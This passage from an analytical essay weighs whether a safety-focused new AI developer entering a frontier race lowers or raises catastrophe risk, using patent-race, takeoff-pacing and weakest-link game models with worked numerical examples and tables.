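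The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the idea some theoretical support. As UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains, a firm in the model that commits to a slower and safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too, but only if the commitment is credible. In the same model, however, additional firms shift the industry's resources towards speed. A new careful firm could have both effects on the incumbents, and Δ is the net effect.

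Public information about risks could help governments introduce a common rule, meaning a limit or safety requirement that binds every developer. Such a rule would lower r_E as well as the incumbents' risks. It would also change the chances of winning, probably in favour of developers that already met the requirement, since their rivals would lose the advantage they got from not meeting it.

Carlsmith lists similar ways for a frontier company to help, including demonstrating dangerous behaviour in its models and switching at the right time to using AI for large amounts of safety research. Carlsmith judges that the value of these actions outweighs Anthropic's contribution to racing and to faster progress, but is "less sure than I'd like to be", and is wary of counting on them when they would badly hurt the company's business. A developer might do the most good by leaving the race and publishing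 its safety research, which would reduce q to zero while still lowering the incumbents' risks.

A university or a non-profit institute can publish safety research and warn the public without becoming a competitor, so these benefits count in favour of entry only if they require a place at the frontier. Some probably do, since some safety research needs the largest models. A company that sells a frontier model is also better placed than a university to show that careful practices are commercially possible. Amodei thinks the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind but better from the front, and concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The accounting formula leaves out this drawback because it covers who wins and how safely, but not when.

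## How entry brings powerful AI forward and what the lost months cost

A new developer can bring powerful AI forward even if it never wins the race and no incumbent works any harder. Around 1980, economists explained why with models of patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole reward.

### The luckiest of several developers

Suppose a developer working alone would take ten years on average to build the decisive system, with the same chance of success each month. A second, equally able developer working independently almost exactly doubles the chance that somebody succeeds in a given month, so the average wait for the first success falls to five years. A third developer cuts it to three years and four months, and a fourth to two and a half years. The wait shortens even though no developer works faster, because the race ends at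 the first success and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who succeeds early.

In this kind of race, a developer's chance of winning is its share of the field's combined rate of success, which has the Tullock form, as *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) points out. Any entrant that has probability q of winning therefore also shortens the expected wait for powerful AI by the fraction q. For instance, an entrant that works half as fast as each of two incumbents has a one-in-five chance of winning, and it cuts the expected wait by a fifth, from five years to four.

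This link gives a rough test for careful entry. Let r be the incumbents' average risk, r_E the entrant's risk and T the expected wait in months without the entrant. Suppose also that each lost month adds v percentage points of risk, whoever wins. Entry then lowers total risk by q(r − r_E), because a safer developer sometimes wins, and raises it by qTv, because the race ends sooner. The q cancels, so entry lowers total risk only if

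r − r_E > Tv

If the incumbents' risk is 25%, the entrant's is 10% and the expected wait is 60 months, entry helps as long as each lost month adds less than a quarter of a percentage point to the risk. A stronger entrant makes the benefit or harm larger, but doesn't change whether entry helps.

The test takes the incumbents' pace and precautions as given, and it probably overstates the acceleration. AI developers' progress is not independent, since they use the same chips and read the same papers. A breakthrough in chip design would help all of them at once, and the more their chances of success depend on such shared factors, the less another developer shortens the wait. An entrant that hires its staff from incumbents also slows those incumbents down. AI developers build each model on what they learned from the last, but in the early patent-race models a firm's past research has no effect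 on its current chance of discovery. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that this assumption means no firm can ever pull ahead.

### Whether rivalry makes everyone work harder

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms choose how much to invest in research and pay for it in advance. Each new rival makes a firm more likely to waste its money, so once there are at least two firms, each invests less as others join. The first success still comes sooner, because the new firm adds more than the others withdraw.

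Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the model so that firms pay for most of their research as they go and stop paying when one of them succeeds. In this version, more rivals make every firm work harder. A firm that doesn't succeed today has less chance of succeeding later when it has more rivals, so it has more to gain from succeeding now.

A small calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the discount rate is 5% a year, and a firm's research cost is the square of its yearly success rate (a total cost in Loury's model and a yearly cost in Lee and Wilde's). If a third firm joined two others and all three kept to the original level of effort, the first success would come 33% sooner. Under Loury's assumption, each firm's success rate falls by 7%, and the first success comes 29% sooner. Under Lee and Wilde's, it rises by 16%, and the first success comes 43%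 sooner.

AI developers have both upfront and ongoing costs. They commit to data centres years ahead, and they pay salaries and electricity bills for as long as the race lasts. So patent-race theory gives a fairly firm answer about when the first success will come, but a weak one about effort. Gilbert (2006) surveyed the wider literature on competition and innovation in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and found no prediction that holds across different markets and technologies. Competition generally strengthens the incentive to do research when the inventor gets exclusive rights and weakens it when others may use the same invention. A race for a decisive system looks more like the case of exclusive rights, unless the losers can soon copy the winner.

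Even when the invention is harmless, these races tend to go too fast. Loury found that too many firms enter and that they invest more than is best for society. *Distributional Competition* (2026) attributes this to firms valuing the whole prize, while society gains only from having the invention sooner than a rival would have produced it. If the invention is dangerous, having it sooner may do more harm than good.

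### What a month of delay buys

To estimate the value of lost time, a model has to describe what people would do with that time. Gan does this for the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also proposes regulation, calls this period takeoff.

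Each of Gan's labs has its own compute, which doubles every six months. At full speed, a lab uses half of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Better models speed up research, so the first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three.

If a lab halves its capability research share to 25%, takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this short because doubling research compute speeds up research by only about 40%, and because a lab that goes slowly at first has far more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

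Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that makes every later model safer. At the 5% share, a year of this research cuts the hazard at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes state hazard, the danger from models already in use, from step hazard, the danger from training stronger ones. State hazard accumulates with every month, while step hazard accumulates with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan explains that slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. The benefit of going slowly comes entirely from what labs learn about safety in the meantime.

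The value of a month, V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H. Gan calculates H by adding up the monthly hazard over the whole of takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. When labs race at full speed, the knowledge gained in an extra month lowers H by about 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.026, so V is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month. An extra month would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

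V measures only danger, but earlier AI might also bring earlier cures. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the death of Amodei's father from a disease that became curable a few years later, yet still argues for slower progress, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

### When a racing lab stops speeding up

A lab in Gan's model compares what it would gain by finishing a month earlier with the part of the added hazard that it takes into account. In equilibrium, when all N labs make the same choice, the two are equal where

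V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later. The contest sensitivity κ is Gan's measure of decisiveness per month of head start. The last term, π, is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

An example with three labs shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each lab's existing business is worth 100 and the prize is worth 300. A lab level with its rivals then expects 100 plus a third of 300, or 200 in total, which makes π one half. At Gan's value for κ of 0.075, a month's head start raises the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That is worth 5, or 2.5% of the 200 it expects. Getting everything a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, so finishing a month earlier gains the lab 2.75%.

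The lab weighs this against only its own part of the hazard. If each of three labs contributes a third, one lab's extra month of delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by V/3. The lab therefore keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches 2.75%, which happens when V is about 8.3%.

If a common rule slows all labs down together, the full hazard counts in their decision and no lab loses ground to another, so the only downside for them is getting their money later. They would then choose to keep delaying until another month was worth just 0.25%. Racing labs accept a delay only if a month is worth at least 33 times as much.

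Adding another lab raises the hurdle because each lab's part of the hazard shrinks and there is one more rival to take the prize from. The new lab's own business makes the prize a smaller part of the industry's value, but this never fully offsets the effect of the extra rival.

| Labs | Value a month must have | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
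| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, adding a third lab brings powerful AI forward by almost ten months and raises risk by 22 percentage points. A fourth brings it forward by another three and a half months and adds 6 points. A fifth changes nothing, but only because four labs already put as much compute as they can into capability research. The model assumes they use 5% of their compute for safety, and they put the other 95% into capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. The model leaves revenue from customers during takeoff out of the labs' payoffs. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably stop well short of 95%.

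All of this acceleration comes from labs choosing to race harder. In Gan's model, a lab's compute determines its finish date with no randomness, so the patent-race effect would add to this acceleration. The new lab also brings its own compute, instead of drawing on a fixed pool as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Most of the pressure to move fast comes from the prize. If winning no longer depended on speed, three labs would cut capability research to 0.33% of their compute, and the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If each lab instead accounted for the full hazard of its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. Making the contest half as decisive would lower the risk to 49%, slightly lower than if the third lab were removed.

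### How far to trust the numbers

The figures for three labs are mostly inputs to the model. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. Gan then chose κ so that three labs would put half their compute into capability research. The model's contribution is to calculate what happens when the number of labs or the rules change.

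The value of a month also rests on the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and calculates how productive safety research must be for this to be true. Gan writes in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so there is no better figure to use.

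The 69-month figure under a common rule also depends on compute doubling every six months for almost six years. A lab would then have nearly 2,900 times its starting compute, so even 0.06% of it would be more than the lab's entire initial research budget. If compute grew more slowly, such a small research share would delay takeoff much longer.

Gan repeats the three-lab calculation with a full-speed risk of 25%, the probability the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. At full speed, a month is worth 1.7%, or about 1.3 percentage points of risk. Racing labs still go much faster than they would under a common rule, and their hurdle is 6.9 times as high. But the prize explains less of the difference, and on average the labs' neglect of the hazard they impose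 on each other explains more.

The calibration breaks down when the full-speed risk is below about 12%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though these aren't estimates for a full-speed takeoff. At such low levels, a month of delay reduces the risk so little that labs would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a prize for speed. An entrant would do much less harm in that case, because the labs would race anyway and each lost month would matter less.

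### Counting the danger that a new lab brings

In the results above, the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so three labs contribute a third each and four contribute a quarter each. A fourth lab adds danger only by changing how fast everyone goes. Gan chose this method to isolate the effect of competition, not to estimate how much danger another lab would add. The method might suit an entrant that takes over part of the incumbents' work, if the incumbents' models become less dangerous as fewer people use them. It suits step hazard less well, because a fourth lab that trains its own frontier models takes a new set of risks.

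Gan alternatively fixes each lab's hazard at a third of the three-lab total. If a fourth lab joined and all four kept the old pace, cumulative hazard would increase by a third and the risk would rise from 75% to 84%.

The labs' incentives change too. Each lab now counts the same hazard from its own research regardless of how many rivals it has, while the prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value. The hurdle peaks at 8.3% with three labs, then falls to 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A fourth lab therefore makes the others slow down a little, but each would have to cut its own cumulative hazard by a quarter to offset the newcomer's.

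Gan finds that total risk rises with each additional lab, from one to five, but presents this as a numerical result that might not hold for other values. The risk is about 55% with two labs. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a risk of about 83% with four labs and 87% with five, and a research share of about 43% with four and 34% with five.

Showing that entry made no incumbent go faster therefore answers only half of the objection. If every lab is a separate source of danger, the total risk can rise even as every lab in the race becomes more careful. By this count, the fifth lab still adds about 4 percentage points of risk, so later entrants aren't excused because the field is already crowded.

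### Can the entrant's safety research make up for the lost time?

A careful entrant can try to make the remaining months more useful by doing research that helps every lab learn about safety faster. Each month then removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard, but there is also less hazard left to remove. When safety research is weak, the first effect is stronger and the value of a month rises. At Gan's main settings, the two effects nearly cancel for racing labs, and making safety research 10% more productive lowers the value of a month by 2%.

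Racing labs speed up when safety research improves, which cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit. If safety research became twice as productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 32%. But three racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to the 95% limit, so the risk would fall only to 44%.

The remaining benefit is still large. A third lab raises the risk from 53% to 75%, and by interpolation, safety research across the whole industry would have to become about 70% more productive to bring it back to 53%. A fourth lab would need an improvement of a little under 20% to offset the risk it adds. These figures use Gan's main method of counting, which assumes that a new lab brings no separate danger, so they understate how much an entrant would have to contribute.

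An entrant could also persuade its rivals to spend more on safety. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the minimum that the AI Futures Project suggests the government could eventually require, the risk would fall to 54%. That would almost cancel the effect of the third lab's arrival, even though the labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. A lab that improves only its own practices has much less effect. Gan finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

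### When lost months cost little or nothing

The case against acceleration depends on people learning something useful about safety in the time that delay provides. If safety knowledge doesn't accumulate, a month of delay only prolongs exposure to models already in use. V is then negative at every research share, neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down, and an entrant that sped up the field would lower the risk. If instead all the danger came from training stronger models, and still nobody learned anything, the pace would not affect the risk.

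Each month of exposure also matters more when takeoff is short, because the same danger is spread over fewer months. With a nine-month takeoff, an extra month of exposure at full speed loses 6.4% instead of 2.6%, while the knowledge gained is worth about the same, so a month of delay is worth roughly half as much as in an 18-month takeoff.

Safety can also improve without any effort by the labs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, whatever the two firms in the model do. There is no danger while both firms stay below the threshold, and above it the hazard grows with the gap. For each month that entry brings powerful AI forward, the threshold has one month less to rise. If the threshold rises quickly, this loss is large for firms close to it.

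Which months are lost also matters. The AI Futures Project considers time late in takeoff much more valuable than time early on, because going too fast is more dangerous late in takeoff and smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan similarly places three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the last three months. The estimates of 1.3 to 2 percentage points per month are far above the quarter of a point used in the test for careful entry, but that figure was for an average month over a five-year wait. Most of those months would come before takeoff, when safety researchers have weaker AI to study and to help them.

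A change in one company's schedule may also shift the arrival of dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the change. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks while continuing other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. By the same reasoning, an entrant that starts a large training run six weeks early might bring them forward by only a few days. Lifland also thinks that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, which is consistent with the extra four years that the labs in Gan's model take under a common rule.

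An entrant that only made takeoff start sooner would therefore do less damage per month lost than one that shortened takeoff itself. But a developer that joins early and succeeds is still in the race when takeoff begins, and in Gan's model one more rival is enough to make the others rush through the most dangerous months.

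## Whose mistake causes the catastrophe

A careful entrant can lower the total risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on which developers can cause a catastrophe. Suppose again that the two incumbents have risks of 30% and 20%, the careful entrant has a risk of 10%, and all three are equally likely to win. Suppose also that the incumbents don't react to the entrant.

| Who can cause a catastrophe | Risk before entry | Risk after entry |
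|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 25% | 20% |
| Every developer, separately | 44% | 49.6% |
| Only the least careful developer | 30% | 30% |

If only the winner matters, the entrant lowers the average risk, as before. If every developer can fail separately, a good outcome requires all of them to avoid disaster. The chance of this is 70% × 80% = 56% before entry, and the entrant cuts it to 56% × 90% = 50.4%. To offset the risk it adds, the entrant would have to reduce the incumbents' combined risk from 44% to 37.8%. If only the least careful developer matters, the entrant has no effect while the incumbent with a 30% risk is still racing.

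### What each case would mean for AI

Only the winner's mistakes matter if the first sufficiently powerful system ends the race, either because its owner can stop everyone else or because the system itself takes control. This is partly true by definition in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, since a team whose reckless AI causes a disaster before anyone else finishes counts as the winner. The assumption that the danger ends with the first success is harder to accept. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the first artificial general intelligence might be harmless while more powerful systems built later are not. In that case, a careful winner would also have to keep the later systems safe, including those of its rivals.

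Developers are separate sources of danger if several of them have dangerous systems at about the same time and each can fail in its own way. One lab might make a mistake in training while another lets thieves copy its model. The hazards then add up across labs, as in one version of Gan's model.

The least careful developer decides the outcome if the main uncertainty is about the technology rather than the people building it. Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was a question of physics, with the same answer for American and German scientists. The equivalent for AI might be how much a system can do independently before people lose control of it. If all labs use similar methods, this limit is about the same for all of them, and the most permissive lab will cross it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives another reason to worry about the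 least cautious developer: even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe.

The risks from different labs probably partly overlap. Three labs that each have a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of 27% if their failures are independent, but only 10% if they would all fail in the same circumstances. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, assume that developers' risks are positively correlated because the industry has converged on similar methods. An entrant that copied the incumbents' methods would then add less risk than an equally risky one that used its own.

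But correlated risks can also make developers hurry. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each decide whether to release a product early or test it for longer. Stronger correlation makes a premature release more likely, because it raises the chance that both products are safe, and a head start is valuable when they are.

### The most reckless player sets the level

Polborn studies the case in which the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player. Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its AI, measured by x. A catastrophe occurs if any player's x reaches a threshold that nobody knows in advance, and F(x) is the probability that this threshold is at most x. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore F(x_max), where x_max is the highest x chosen.

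Looser restrictions also improve a player's chances in the Tullock contest for the prize, which has decisiveness *a*. If a catastrophe costs every player 1, player i's value for winning is π_i (unrelated to the π in Gan's formula), and its expected payoff is

U_i = [1 − F(x_max)] × π_i × x_i^a / (x_1^a + … + x_N^a) − F(x_max)

A player that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions a little and raise its chance of winning without changing the risk of catastrophe, because somebody else is still looser. It therefore keeps relaxing until it is as loose as the loosest player, so in any equilibrium without random choices, all the players have the same x, however much their values differ.

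Polborn suggests that the model also fits criminal gangs that fight over a city and fear a government crackdown on all of them. A gang less violent than its rivals can gain ground by becoming more violent, and this doesn't make a crackdown more likely until the gang matches the most violent one.

A common level lasts only if no player wants to be looser than the rest. The player with the highest value for winning, π_N, has the most to gain from being looser, so if that player accepts the level, the others do too. The possible equilibrium levels therefore depend on π_N but not on the other players' preferences.

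A similar incentive appears in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the hazard depends only on the more advanced of two firms. Even when the leader pauses to let safety catch up, the trailing firm develops at full speed until the two are level, because its progress adds no danger until then.

### What happens to a careful entrant

In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of a catastrophe rises in proportion to x, and π_N is 0.1. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points, winning is worth 10 points to the most reckless player. With two such players and a decisiveness of 3, the risk in the safest equilibrium is 6.7%.

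Suppose a careful developer with a value of 0.01 joins them. It loosens its restrictions to match theirs, and the risk in the safest equilibrium becomes 6.1%. The small improvement comes from having a third competitor, not from the entrant's caution, since the risk would also be 6.1% if its value were 0.1. But if its value were 0.2, it would be the most reckless developer, and the risk would rise to 11%. An entrant's preferences can therefore raise the risk in this race but can't lower it.

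Replacing one of the two incumbents with the careful developer wouldn't help either, because the remaining incumbent would keep the risk at 6.7%. Replacing both with careful developers would lower it to 0.7%.

The argument that everyone matches the loosest player has one exception. A player whose π_i is zero, as Compton's was at first, gains nothing from a better chance of winning. Such an entrant could keep its own AI completely safe, but the other players would still determine the risk.

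### Why two players are the worst case

A single developer wins whatever it does, so it takes no risk. All the danger comes from the arrival of a second developer, which in the example raises the risk from zero to 6.7% at a decisiveness of 3 and to 42% at a decisiveness of 30, even though both developers fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win. If a small advantage is decisive enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, however little the developers value winning.

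Adding players then reduces the risk in the safest equilibrium if π_N is at most 1. To see why, suppose the two players are at a risk of 6.7% and one loosens its restrictions by 1%. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 50.75%, which is worth 0.07 points. The risk of catastrophe rises by 0.067 percentage points, and in a catastrophe the player would lose 100 points plus the 5 points it expects from the contest. Its expected loss is also 0.07 points, so it has no reason to loosen further.

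In a field of three, the same 1% raises a player's chance of winning by only 0.67 percentage points, and in a field of ten by 0.27 points. Each player's loss from a catastrophe hardly changes, because "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die", as Polborn puts it. Players in a larger field have slightly less to lose, because they expect a smaller prize if they survive. But when the value of winning is no greater than the loss from a catastrophe, the smaller gain in their chance of winning outweighs this.

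Polborn's formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium of the example is

risk = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + π_N/N) / ((N − 1) × a × π_N)]

This formula comes from checking that no player gains by loosening its restrictions slightly. It doesn't check for large changes, which matter when there are many players. With ten players and a decisiveness of 3, the formula gives a risk of 2.6%. But a player who doubled its x at that point would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 47%. This is worth about 3.5 points, while the added risk costs only 2.6 points, so the players wouldn't stay there. Requiring that no change of any size pays gives higher risks:

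| Players | Decisiveness 3: Polborn's formula | Decisiveness 3: all changes checked | Decisiveness 30: Polborn's formula | Decisiveness 30: all changes checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

Two players are still the worst case in this example, but adding players lowers the risk less than the formula suggests. Polborn's general proof has the same gap, so it doesn't establish that more players always lower the risk.

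### How much depends on the assumptions

The game also has more reckless equilibria than the safest one. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because a player that keeps its restrictions when everyone else has removed theirs only reduces its chance of winning. In the example, every common level between the safest equilibrium and complete recklessness is also an equilibrium. An entrant that lowers the safest level from 6.7% to 6.1% therefore achieves little if the players expect each other to be much more reckless than that.

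Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium for a reason drawn from research on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described "weakest-link" goods, for which the amount available to everyone equals the smallest individual contribution. Safety in Polborn's model is a good of this kind. Hirshleifer showed that people under-provide such goods less than ordinary public goods, where the contributions add up, and argued that the best equilibrium is a natural one to coordinate on. Polborn's conclusion is much more pessimistic because the players are also in a contest, and a player that contributes less safety than its rivals becomes more likely to beat them.

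*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported the prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods. But its subjects moved in turn, which makes coordination easier because, as Polborn notes, only the best equilibrium then survives. AI developers don't take turns. Private information could make matters worse. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg) found that when people know only their own costs of contributing, a weakest-link good has several equilibria and even the best is inefficient.

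Polborn also assumes that players with equal restrictions are equally strong. Suppose the careful entrant wins 80% of the time under equal restrictions, and each of the two incumbents wins 10%. The entrant still loosens its restrictions to match theirs. But an incumbent now gains much less by loosening slightly further, so the risk falls from 6.7% to 3.4%. If this entrant valued winning as much as the incumbents do, its own incentive to loosen restrictions would determine how loose they became, and the risk would be 4.3%. Caution can therefore matter in a weakest-link race if the careful developer is far ahead of the others.

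Loosening restrictions costs nothing in the main model. This seems reasonable for precautions such as testing, since skipping them saves a developer money, but training a larger model is expensive. Polborn considers a version in which x is a costly investment in the dangerous technology. Players with similar values still choose the same x, but a player that cares considerably less about winning may choose a lower one. If the direct cost is high enough, players no longer all become completely reckless, even in a very decisive contest. A careful entrant could then remain more careful than the incumbents, although the most aggressive incumbent would still determine the risk.

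The model doesn't include when powerful AI arrives, so an entrant in the model can't do harm by making it arrive sooner. In a real race, any benefit from a third or fourth player has to be weighed against the months lost if its entry speeds up development.

### Changing only who can cause the catastrophe

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually raise the risk, while Polborn found the opposite beyond two players. Their models differ in several ways, but it is possible to change one assumption in Polborn's example and leave everything else alone. If only the winner can cause a catastrophe, the risks at a decisiveness of 3 are as follows:

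| Players | Only the winner can cause a catastrophe | Only the least careful player can |
|---|---|---|
| Two incumbents | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Two incumbents and a third player like them | 15.4% | 6.1% |
| Two incumbents and a careful entrant with a value of 0.01 | 12.0% | 6.1% |

Changing the assumption about whose mistake can cause a catastrophe is enough to reverse the effect of adding a similar competitor. When only the winner can cause one, each player has less reason to hold back when it faces more competitors, because its own recklessness is less likely to matter. In Polborn's original version, the least cautious player endangers everyone whether or not it wins, so adding competitors doesn't weaken its reason to hold back in this way.

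Polborn also co-authored the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which adding firms increases risk. The reassuring result about additional competitors therefore shouldn't be applied to AI races in general.

The entrant's caution also matters much more when only the winner can cause a catastrophe. It makes the risk 3.4 percentage points lower than it would be with a third player like the incumbents, whereas in the weakest-link race it makes no difference. Even so, the risk is the same as it was before the entrant joined. The entrant wins 18% of the time, with a risk of 9.6% when it does, but its arrival leads the incumbents to loosen their restrictions, which raises their risk from 12.0% to 12.6%.

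## How rivals respond to a new competitor

In the last example, the incumbents became less careful because they had one more rival, and this cancelled the whole benefit of the entrant's caution. The "Race to the Top" that Amodei hopes for depends on rivals copying the entrant's caution instead of taking advantage of it.

### Entry and restraint are opposite changes in speed

A developer that joins a race goes from no speed at all to some speed, however careful it is. An incumbent that shows restraint goes from a higher speed to a lower one. If rivals react to speed, they should therefore react to the two events in opposite ways:

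| | Speed is a strategic complement | Speed is a strategic substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A new developer joins | Incumbents speed up | Incumbents slow down |
| An incumbent slows down | Its rivals slow down | Its rivals speed up |

If speed is a complement, the incumbents speed up when a new developer enters and slow down if it then holds back. Staying out amounts to going as slowly as possible, so the entrant's restraint can at best return the incumbents to the pace they would have kept without it. If speed is a substitute, the incumbents slow down when the entrant arrives and speed up again if it later holds back.

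An entrant can still make its rivals more careful than they would have been without it, but only if they respond to something other than its speed. They might respond to how safe it is, for example, or use its safety research.

### More firms and more speed

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a faster firm is more likely to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm's progress toward AGI.

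When more firms share the industry's fixed resources, they move some of those resources from safety to speed, because having rivals changes what a firm gains by going faster. A firm without rivals that moves an engineer from safety to speed only gets AGI sooner, while a firm with rivals also becomes more likely to beat them. This second gain benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole, because one of the firms will win anyway. As the number of firms grows, AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

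The result best fits an entrant that hires the incumbents' engineers and buys chips the incumbents would otherwise have bought. An entrant that attracts new money to AI also increases the industry's total resources, which is a separate change.

#### Racing for something that isn't worth having

In the model, firms expect to gain from AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they expect to lose from AGI and still race to build it.

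A new competitor can lower every firm's expected payoff from the race, even if it doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the winner gains 100 points, every firm loses 100 points in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% however many firms compete. With two equal firms, each has a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of suffering a catastrophe, so each expects to gain 20 points. With three firms, each expects to gain about 7 points. With four, each expects to gain nothing, and with five, each expects to lose 4.

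The fifth firm would still join, because the other four would build AGI without it. It expects to lose 20 points if it stays out but only 4 if it joins. Its gain of 16 points comes entirely from the other four firms, which each end up 4 points worse off. If its entry also raised the risk, as additional firms do in the actual model, the five firms together would be worse off. UChicago Harris suggests that this helps explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions of dollars on it.

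The critical size also determines whether more resources make the race safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because they can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical size, more resources raise the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Founding another developer goes against the advice to limit competitors, and it could push the field past the critical size.

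#### Commitments and public projects

Firms' speeds in the model are strategic complements, so when one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too. Every firm can end up better off, including the one that commits. This result is more encouraging for a careful incumbent than for a careful entrant. The entrant's commitment slows its rivals compared with a race in which it entered at full speed, but they would have faced one fewer competitor if it had stayed out.

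Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do find that one kind of entrant, a cautious public project, can help. UChicago Harris describes it as a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed, offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private competitors to be more cautious. Harris also says that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

One possible reason for the competitors' caution is that losing to a careful rival is less frightening. With the same 100 points at stake as before, a firm that would have a 10% risk of catastrophe if it won expects 80 points from winning. If a rival with a 30% risk wins instead, the firm expects to lose 30 points, so winning is 110 points better than losing. If a public project with a 2% risk wins, the firm expects to lose only 2 points, so winning is 82 points better. The firm therefore has about a quarter less to gain from beating the public project.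 This is true only if the firm fears a catastrophe and believes that the project is careful. A firm that cares only about the prize gains just as much from beating either rival.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues limit their conclusion to "some environments". They also measure welfare, which includes the benefits of AGI as well as the danger, so welfare can improve without the risk falling. A public project can accept losing the race, but a private company that depends on investors and customers may find it harder to keep putting safety first, so the result does not automatically apply to a developer like Anthropic.

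### How the prize changes the reaction

In Gan's model of takeoff, a lab's reaction to a rival's slowdown depends on how the prize, Π, compares with the value of each lab's own business, B. If N labs are moving at the same pace and one slows down a little, the others slow down too when

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up when the prize is smaller than this. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times a lab's business. With four it has to be worth more than eight times as much, and with five more than 15 times.

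The condition depends on what a month's head start is worth to a lab with a probability p of winning. The head start raises that probability by about κp(1 − p), where κ is the contest sensitivity. But the lab would risk everything it expects to own, which is B + Πp, so it compares the gain with that total:

gain from a month's head start = κΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp)

When a rival slows down, a lab's chance of winning, p, rises. In a race with three or more evenly matched labs, this makes a head start more useful, because p starts below one half, the value at which p(1 − p) is largest. But the lab also has more to lose in a catastrophe. This second effect matters more as the prize grows, and if the prize is large enough, the lab slows down too.

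Here are the results when each lab's business is worth 100 and the prize is worth 300, as in Gan's main calibration:

| Number of level labs | Each lab's chance of winning | Value of a month's head start | What each lab expects to own | Gain as a share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.6 | 250 | 2.25% |
| 3 | 33% | 5.0 | 200 | 2.50% |
| 4 | 25% | 4.2 | 175 | 2.41% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.6 | 160 | 2.25% |

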